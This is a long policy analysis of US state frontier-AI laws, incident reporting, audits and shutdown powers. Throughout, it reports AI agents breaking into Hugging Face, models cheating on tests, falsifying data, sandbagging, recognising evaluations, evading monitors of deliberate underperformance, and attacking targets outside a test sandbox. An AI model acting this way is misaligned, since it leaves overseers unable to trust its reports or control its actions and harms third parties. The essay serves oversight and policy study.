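A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A broader definition would cover a great many incidents. METR has found that models "routinely" try to cheat on its hardest tests, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the break-in. If developers had to report every agent that tried something forbidden, a small state office could miss the few reports that mattered.

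Incident reports can also be dangerous to keep. An early report from OpenAI might have described a flaw in widely used software before the manufacturer had fixed it. Public agencies are frequent targets of cyberattacks, and Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that one had just forced a California city to shut down its systems, including its 911 service. A broad duty to report incidents could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic chose to search its old logs, and it might have hesitated if every discovery had exposed it to a fine.

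The case for a broader reporting duty is that a state needs to hear about failures before they become disasters. If an AI system had killed 50 people, the state would already know without a report. Arnold and Llerena also object that the current test requires a developer to establish deception and increased risk before it reports, when reporting is meant to help uncover them. They would have developers report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or expose safety and security failures.

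Aviation adopted near-miss reporting after a similar failure to share a warning. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the federal government set up a confidential system for pilots to report such events. NASA runs it, so the aviation regulator doesn't see the pilots' names. The regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. NASA removes identifying details and publishes warnings for everyone to use.

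Like this system, the state AI laws keep reports confidential, but they don't provide immunity or regular warnings to others in the industry. A state could add both. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers report most near misses periodically, in combined and anonymous form, and that states reserve urgent deadlines for the most serious events. Large developers could send a list of near misses with the summaries of internal risk they already send California. The urgent deadlines could apply to any unauthorized entry into another organization's systems, which would include the incidents involving Hugging Face and the Medicare files, as well as Anthropic's three breaches, but not every failed attempt to cheat.

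Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the OpenAI incident. His argument is reasonable, because the bill would have required reports when a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, even without deception or injury. But the incident would still have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that point, which also makes SB 53's coverage uncertain.

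In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days earlier. OpenAI's proposal covers conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This would include the break-in at Hugging Face and probably some of the agents' activity in May, when they used other people's Hugging Face credentials they had found online. It might not include the takeover that OpenAI discovered on July 5, because the agents had seized one of OpenAI's own systems. That was the only incident where a prompt report could have warned a state just before the attack on Hugging Face.

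## Would today's audits detect the failures of more capable systems?

Today's audits would probably catch a developer that ignored its own rules, but they could easily miss a dangerous ability or tendency in the model itself. Finding a hidden one takes a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do or tends to do. An Illinois auditor will mostly rely on the tests the developer ran, so the audit is likely to miss whatever those tests missed.

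### Models change faster than a yearly audit

One widely used measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. The research organization METR estimates it by giving models software tasks and timing human experts on the same work. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures how difficult the tasks are, and that a model may finish them much faster than a person would.

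Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the time horizon was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in the year between two audits. It would grow about 22-fold in the almost 18 months between the signing of SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the start of the audit duty on January 1, 2028. If the best model could handle a two-hour task when Governor Pritzker signed the act, the best model when the duty begins could handle a 44-hour task, which is more than a full working week.

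These multiples depend heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days over its full series, which goes back to GPT-2. At that slower rate, the time horizon would grow less than fourfold in a year and about sevenfold before the first audit date.

METR also warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy". In March 2026, METR (2026) described a correction that had lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 percent. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks as contrived and the group of people METR timed as small and biased. A longer time horizon also doesn't in itself make a model dangerous.

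The states also receive other reports between audits, and company procedures go out of date more slowly than models do. For example, a rule that staff must investigate every security alert is as useful for next year's model as for this year's.

The delay does more damage when the procedure is a test. In 2028, an auditor might confirm that a developer faithfully ran a test it chose in 2026, even though every new model now gets a perfect score and the result no longer distinguishes a safe model from a dangerous one. METR, whose main work is measuring models, already has this problem with its own tasks.

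### How many tests does it take to see a rare failure?

Suppose a model does something dangerous at random, on average once in every 100,000 runs. Testers who ran it 10,000 times would have about a 90 percent chance (0.99999^10,000) of never seeing the behavior. They would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If customers ran the model a million times a day, the behavior would occur about ten times a day.

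The odds get worse if the model can tell when it is being tested. If *p* is the probability of the failure in one run, *n* the number of test runs, and *r* the share of tests in which the model recognizes the test and behaves well, the chance of missing the failure is:

(1 − *p*)^(*n* × (1 − *r*))

If *r* is three quarters, only 2,500 of the 10,000 runs can reveal the failure, and the testers miss it about 97.5 percent of the time.

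As models fail less often, testers need more runs to find the failures that remain. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time. Before the release, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A test of 100 runs would have missed this about 84 percent of the time. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were plenty to detect the problem in that model.

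In a larger test, OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI employees in a simulated workspace, while another model monitored it for misconduct. The monitor raised 34 flags for serious actions, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It raised none at the highest level, which covers actions that are part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's wishes. This is encouraging, but zero cases in 54,218 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as one in 18,000.

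These calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use. METR (2026) estimated that measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99 percent of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. With less variety, testers could miss the kind of task the model would fail in practice, because running one scenario 10,000 times reveals little about a different one.

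Testers are more likely to detect a failure if they create situations that make it more likely to occur. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking tests where earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out internet access, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. All the targets were simulated.

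In the best-known failure of 2026, more than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so the behavior was common under those conditions. A small test could have revealed it if someone had safely recreated the conditions and looked for it.

### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in one model, o3, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. In an experimental training run, the rate of such mentions rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The researchers found that recognizing a test made covert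 actions less likely, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from evaluation awareness.

Researchers have since found more signs of this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favored their grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning continued.

Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of the coding tasks that OpenAI simulated, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was much higher in Apollo's tests, reaching 50.6 percent when Astra was set to reason for as long as possible. If Astra recognized tests at that rate and behaved well whenever it did, 10,000 runs would miss a one-in-100,000 failure about 95 percent of the time. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, because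 of Astra's awareness of being tested and the short time Apollo had for testing.

A model that mentions a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. When OpenAI looked only at coding tasks where neither model had shown signs of knowing it was being tested, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than its predecessor. The comparison can't rule out unstated awareness, but it suggests that Astra's better results weren't just a response to being tested.

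Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the UK institute's tests, Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. If Astra attacked outside targets only because it had identified them as fake, the tests overstated the danger. But a model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. The institute noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

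### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often have a second model, a monitor, read this reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. Monitorability is how well the monitor can detect what the first model is doing. OpenAI reported that it was substantially lower for Astra's reasoning than for that of earlier models. Astra tended to write less and often left out the evidence a monitor would need.

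Astra also had more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an arbitrary rule about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In reasoning of similar length, Astra followed the rule 60.9 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 1.7 percent. OpenAI treats this ability as an early warning because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide its intentions. When researchers told Astra to underperform on tests without being noticed, it evaded monitors designed to detect deliberate underperformance.

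OpenAI justified releasing the model anyway on the grounds that these findings came mostly from tests in which researchers had asked it to evade monitoring. The company found no evidence that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. In the sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules.

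This is a reasonable defense of one release, but OpenAI doubts it will hold for later ones. If monitorability keeps falling at this rate, the company expects to soon have much less confidence that its current systems can detect many kinds of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) therefore calls for audit methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

Competition could speed up the decline. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly sure that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

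According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the ability to observe how a model behaves is critical under some regulatory regimes. None of the three state laws sets a minimum level of monitorability. A state could at least require developers to measure it and publish the results, as OpenAI did voluntarily, and an auditor could then check the measurements.

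### What auditors find with different access

Researchers have tested auditing methods by training models with a known flaw and asking other people to find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the software that graded its answers, even when this made the answers worse for users. For example, if the software was supposed to give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, the model would add chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not.

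That result favors deep access, but it comes from one model, and the teams knew there was something to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder problem. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is, so that a test for a dangerous ability gives false reassurance. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, had one team prepare five models. Two would underperform on certain tests unless they received a hidden signal. The other three did not sandbag, though two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. A second team had to decide which models were sandbagging.

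In the first phase, the second team spent up to 160 staff hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception inside the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It found all three honest models suspicious, and wrote that it was "confident" that a developer should deploy only one model, which turned out to be sandbagging.

In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question brought out its full ability, which helped the team catch the model it had previously recommended. The team still got only two of five right, partly because it ran out of time to train every model on every test, and partly because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too.

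Taylor and colleagues caution against reading too much into the exact scores. They used one team of auditors and ten models, including those in an easier practice round, and they trained the sandbagging into the models. A model that started sandbagging on its own might be easier to catch, because its reasoning might reveal the plan, or harder, because it might resist the auditors' methods.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a newer, larger benchmark, tests auditing methods on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, including excessive deference to users and secret political loyalties. Direct questions do not reveal the behavior in any of the models. The researchers built an AI agent to investigate the models with a set of auditing tools, and how often its audits succeeded varied greatly with how each model had been trained. Models trained on made-up documents about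 a behavior were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it, and further training not to disclose the behavior made the audits harder. Success in auditing one kind of model is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on another.

Outside testers of real models usually get less access than the researchers in these experiments. Apollo had three days with Astra, and it could read the model's reasoning and run large numbers of tests on two of those days. It had no access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. The Illinois act does not guarantee auditors access to training data, which helped Anthropic's teams, or permission to train a model, which helped the British team.

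### Audits after a new capability or an incident

The simplest remedy for the timing problem is to audit more often or in response to important events. A legislature could require an extra audit when a model crosses a capability threshold in the developer's framework, when the developer starts using a much more capable model internally, or after an incident. None of this requires new research. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 1.7-fold between quarterly audits, compared with eightfold between annual ones.

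How well this worked would depend on the trigger. If the trigger were the developer's own thresholds, a company could delay the audit by setting them high. METR considers its time horizon measure, an outside alternative, unreliable for the best models. It also needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation and skips some models. An incident trigger that used the states' current definition of a critical safety incident might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

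METR has tried a form of assessment that isn't tied to model releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the assessment to cover whole companies and to be repeated periodically. A state could require the same kind of assessment, but the developers in METR's exercise approved what confidential information it could publish. A statute would have to specify what could be published about companies that didn't want to take part.

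### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months and can follow a model through training and internal use.

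On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. The first agreements followed that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed up four organizations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms differ considerably:

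| Evaluator and developer | Access | What the developer can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrowly defined confidential details; METR can publicly question a redaction |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, though not simply because it is unfavorable; some information from conversations with staff |
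| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs | Non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The restriction on internal models matters most for loss of control, because an unreleased model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

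In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He also thought Goodfire's role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's researchers understand and correct their models, looked a lot like contract work. The rest of the program has more potential for independent findings. METR, for example, will set its own priorities as it searches OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.

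Both companies choose their own evaluators, which is a problem for independence. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. Anthropic's evaluators other than METR have narrower rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs permission to publish.

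Accenture, the consulting company Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Transluce, by contrast, is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

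A state statute could make these voluntary terms mandatory. It could list what an evaluator must be allowed to see, including internal models and their reasoning. It could also forbid the developer from redacting a finding because it is embarrassing, and require that a state agency receive the full report. METR proposed in October that developers also permit private interviews with staff. A mandate this intrusive would invite the constitutional challenges that already threaten the Illinois audit, and few people are qualified to do the work. Access alone also isn't enough, since the British team had the models' weights and still misjudged three of the five.

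### Making the developer argue that its model is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its platform is safe, and a regulator examines the argument.

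AI developers have begun to write similar documents. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research was very low, and METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to non-public material. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the review. OpenAI has started to prepare safety cases for training, and Transluce will be able to read some of them.

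The claims that Apollo will examine at OpenAI show what a safety case about loss of control might contain. In outline, the claims are that training did not reward the model for undermining its developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke it to do so, that it has not tried during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. An auditor could examine each claim separately. Evaluation awareness weakens the claim about tests, and falling monitorability weakens the claim about monitors, so a convincing case for a model like Astra would need other evidence for both.

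A state could require a safety case now, which would be a considerable change from current laws. A developer would have to argue that its model was safe enough, and an outside reviewer could reject the argument even if the developer had followed every procedure. But the legislature could not ensure that good evidence existed, and a poor safety case can do harm. After a British Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had been largely a paperwork exercise. Its writers had assumed that the plane was safe and missed dangers that a careful review would have found.

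### Looking inside the model, and automating the search

Two other remedies depend more heavily on unsolved research. One is interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. If researchers could reliably tell from those computations that a model was hiding an ability or an aim, it would matter much less whether the model recognized a test or wrote down its reasoning. In the British experiment, probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tests. But they also raised false alarms about models with harmless habits, and the team did not consider them reliable.

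Automated auditing uses AI agents that can run thousands of varied tests on a model overnight, which helps find rare failures and eases the shortage of human auditors. But *AuditBench* shows that these agents perform unevenly even on models whose flaws were planted by the researchers. Nobody knows in advance what flaws a real model has, so if an agent finds nothing, the model may be safe or the agent may have missed the problem. The agent may also share the weaknesses of the model it examines, especially if the same company built both.

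A statute could require developers to give auditors access to a model's weights and enough computing power to use these methods. It could also fund research, or require developers to report how well their detectors perform on models with known flaws. It could not sensibly require an auditor to certify that a model has no hidden aims, because nobody yet knows how to show that.

### The failures that compliance audits can catch

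Compliance audits can still be useful despite these limits, because companies often fail in ordinary ways. Apollo argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. One such control is monitoring, and an accountant with some technical help can check whether it covers every place the model is running.

Both companies' 2026 incidents involved this kind of lapse. OpenAI let its hacking tests continue after the June alert, and Anthropic's testing partner left an internet connection open. If a framework required staff to confirm that a test environment was isolated, or to suspend a test after a serious alert, an auditor could ask for the record of each check. This requires no advanced science, and the model has no opportunity to recognize the audit because the auditor is examining what people did.

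An annual audit would have found these lapses months after the break-ins. It would help mainly because staff would know in advance that someone would read the records, and because the company would have to correct the problem before the next test. The audit could do harm if the public took a finding that a company had "substantially complied" to mean that its models were safe. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring each published summary to state whether the auditor had tested any models and what access it had.

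The evidence of ordinary negligence may grow. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He blamed a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. If a company's records did contain dozens of such incidents, an auditor could find the pattern by reading them and checking how staff responded to each one.

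## Who could stop a system that its developer no longer controls?

No state official could use a current frontier AI law to shut down a system that had escaped its developer's control. These laws let a state's attorney general sue the developer for a civil penalty after a violation. To stop the system, a state would have to rely on older powers, such as court injunctions and emergency orders. These work mainly through the developer, so they help only while the developer can still switch the system off. The federal government and the European Commission have stronger powers, but neither can stop a copy on a computer that it can't find or has no authority over.

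### Why fines deter poorly

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation, in about 11 minutes, and $3 million, the maximum for a repeat violation in New York and Illinois, in about 34. If a safety procedure delayed a release and cost the company 1 percent of one day's revenue, it would lose about $1.3 million, more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

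The Illinois General Assembly also tied the fines to failures of procedure rather than to loss of control itself. A developer that followed its framework, lost control of a model and reported the loss on time would owe no penalty under the act, however much damage the model did.

Even a far larger fine might not deter a company from risking a catastrophe. One reason is what the economist Steven Shavell, in 1986, called the judgment-proof problem. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond that amount. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage to everyone else is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million. It would save money, on average, by not buying a $200 million safeguard that removed the risk.

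Shavell had argued two years earlier that this is a reason to regulate dangerous activities in advance instead of relying on lawsuits. The argument is stronger when the harm is irreversible, because no payment can bring back the dead or retrieve a model that has spread. Small fines can still encourage a developer to maintain its procedures, especially if a public finding against it would drive customers away.

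### Injunctions, lawsuits and emergency orders

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general seek one against unlawful business practices, and the state could argue that breaking SB 53 is such a practice. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the company. New York's attorney general must normally give five days' notice under the state's main law against persistent business fraud and illegality, though a judge there can issue a temporary order sooner.

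An injunction binds a company, so it can have effects well beyond the state. A California court could order a developer in San Francisco to switch off its servers in Texas or Ireland, and could fine or jail executives who refused. But if someone had copied the model to rented computers in Singapore, the copy would keep running even if the developer fully obeyed the order. California would need another order against whoever controlled those computers, and its courts might have no jurisdiction over that person or company.

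A state also has to know whom to sue. OpenAI did not realize that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. No attorney general could have asked a judge to restrain OpenAI while the attack was under way, because nobody outside the company knew where it was coming from.

Lawsuits for negligence or defective products mostly compensate people for harm they have already suffered. The Illinois act does not let victims sue over violations of the act, but it preserves their ordinary claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against a chatbot company over her son's suicide, so courts may treat some AI applications as products. Damages are easier to collect in other states than a state's penalties are, because those states must generally enforce a judgment that compensates a victim.

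However, some victims of an AI disaster could not recover their losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost income when a gas leak drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles neighborhood. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not sue for negligence over purely financial losses. An AI system that disabled a payment network could similarly cause billions of dollars in losses without injuring anyone or damaging property.

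Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages when a developer causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money, which would address Shavell's problem. But courts normally tie punitive damages to the defendant's misconduct and the actual harm, so a legislature would probably have to change the law first.

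States can also sue over a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia was entitled to an injunction against Tennessee smelters whose fumes were destroying forests in Georgia. A state might use the same theory against a dangerous AI system on servers across its border. But nuisance cases can take decades. The California lawsuit against makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. Courts also disagree about whether the theory covers products. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in a case against an opioid manufacturer.

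Governors can act without waiting for a court. California's Emergency Services Act lists cyberterrorism among the dangers that can justify a state of emergency. The governor may then issue orders with the force of law and take over private property, with compensation. A governor could try to order a data center in the state to cut its power, though a court might have to decide whether an AI system acting on its own counts as one of the dangers in the act. Governors have so far used emergency powers to help victims of cyberattacks. In July 2025, for example, Minnesota's governor sent the National Guard to help St. Paul after an attack on the city's computers.

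| State power | Time needed to take effect | Servers in other states | Copies abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty under a frontier AI law | Months or years | No power to stop them | No power to stop them |
| Temporary restraining order | Hours or days | Yes, if the court has jurisdiction over the company that controls them | Only if that company controls the copies |
| Negligence or product liability suit | Usually years | Damages, enforceable in other states | Damages, if the victim can collect |
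| Public nuisance suit | Usually years, unless a judge grants a temporary order | Yes, through an injunction | Only if the defendant controls the copies |
| Governor's emergency order | Hours | Only through people or companies in the state | Only through people or companies in the state |

### The shutdown duty and the deployment ban

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to build the ability to promptly shut down both the training and every copy of the model under their control. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed the ability to cut off a customer's models. The attorney general could have sought an injunction as well as penalties. The shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, because otherwise publishing a model's weights would have broken the law.

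The first version of New York's RAISE Act banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times those in the final act.

Neither provision would necessarily have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. New York's ban covered deployment, but OpenAI was running an internal test. OpenAI could already stop its hacking tests, but its staff had not understood how serious the warnings were. A shutdown duty would have helped only if it also specified which warnings required a shutdown.

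### The federal order against Fable and Mythos

The federal government has already caused a developer to withdraw its best models worldwide. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance. Gizmodo reported that the government had given Anthropic less than ninety minutes to comply.

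The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a license for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls the legal framework plausible but notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

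The letter's legal basis was weaker than its practical effect. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. Customers who prompt the model also never receive its weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that a foreign company can gain some of the same technology by training its own model on the answers. At least one company sued over the order on June 23.

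The dispute concerned misuse by people, and nobody claimed that the models had escaped. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

The government let more than 100 approved US organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the order four days later, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The law firm adds that restrictions on Mythos remained for organizations outside the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, Fortune, 2026).

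Federal officials can therefore act within hours against a company that controls its models and obeys the law. The order would have been much less useful against a model that had copied itself elsewhere. Leaving such a power undefined is also risky. With this order, the government cut off customers worldwide on disputed evidence that it had not published. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

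Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the letter, provides no such process. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory license or approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could go unreviewed if major developers decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

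### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give the Department of Homeland Security explicit authority to order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23 as H.R. 9917. Slaughter and May mistakenly lists it among state bills.

The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The company would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, to cut off users and to shut the model down. It would also have to report any covered incident within 15 days.

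The incidents are broader than those in the state laws. They include a model that interferes with an order to shut it down, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. None of these has to hurt anyone. Once the secretary of homeland security determined that such an incident had occurred, the department could order a proportionate response:

1. The company would carry out the order as soon as practicable, save the model's weights and activity records, and warn affected users where it could.
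2. It would confirm to the department that it had done so, and officials would check by audit, inspection or other means.
3. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the order would stand.
4. It could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day, more than 15 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue at its May rate. That would give it a much stronger incentive to comply than a state fine would. But the department would rely on the company to carry out the order, and officials would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. If the company had lost the ability to stop the model, the order could do little beyond preserving evidence and warning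 users.

The bill also excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) contrasts this with the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was testing. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left before they attacked. Congress could remove the ambiguity by excluding only behavior that stays inside the test.

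Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said that officials were more likely to misuse it, and that companies might do the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. The Fable order suggests that speed is the lesser problem. Misuse is more serious, because a false alarm could cut off hospitals or utilities that depend on a model. The bill would require officials to consider that danger when writing the rules, and would allow them to order a slowdown or a switch to an older version.

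In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. A more drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would stop training runs that use more than 10^25 operations until a new federal department wrote safety rules. It was also in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

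### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can request documents, test a model and require the provider to reduce serious risks. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability on the European market, or to withdraw or recall the model.

Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $47 billion in turnover, 3 percent would be about $1.4 billion, 470 times the maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois. The Act also presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

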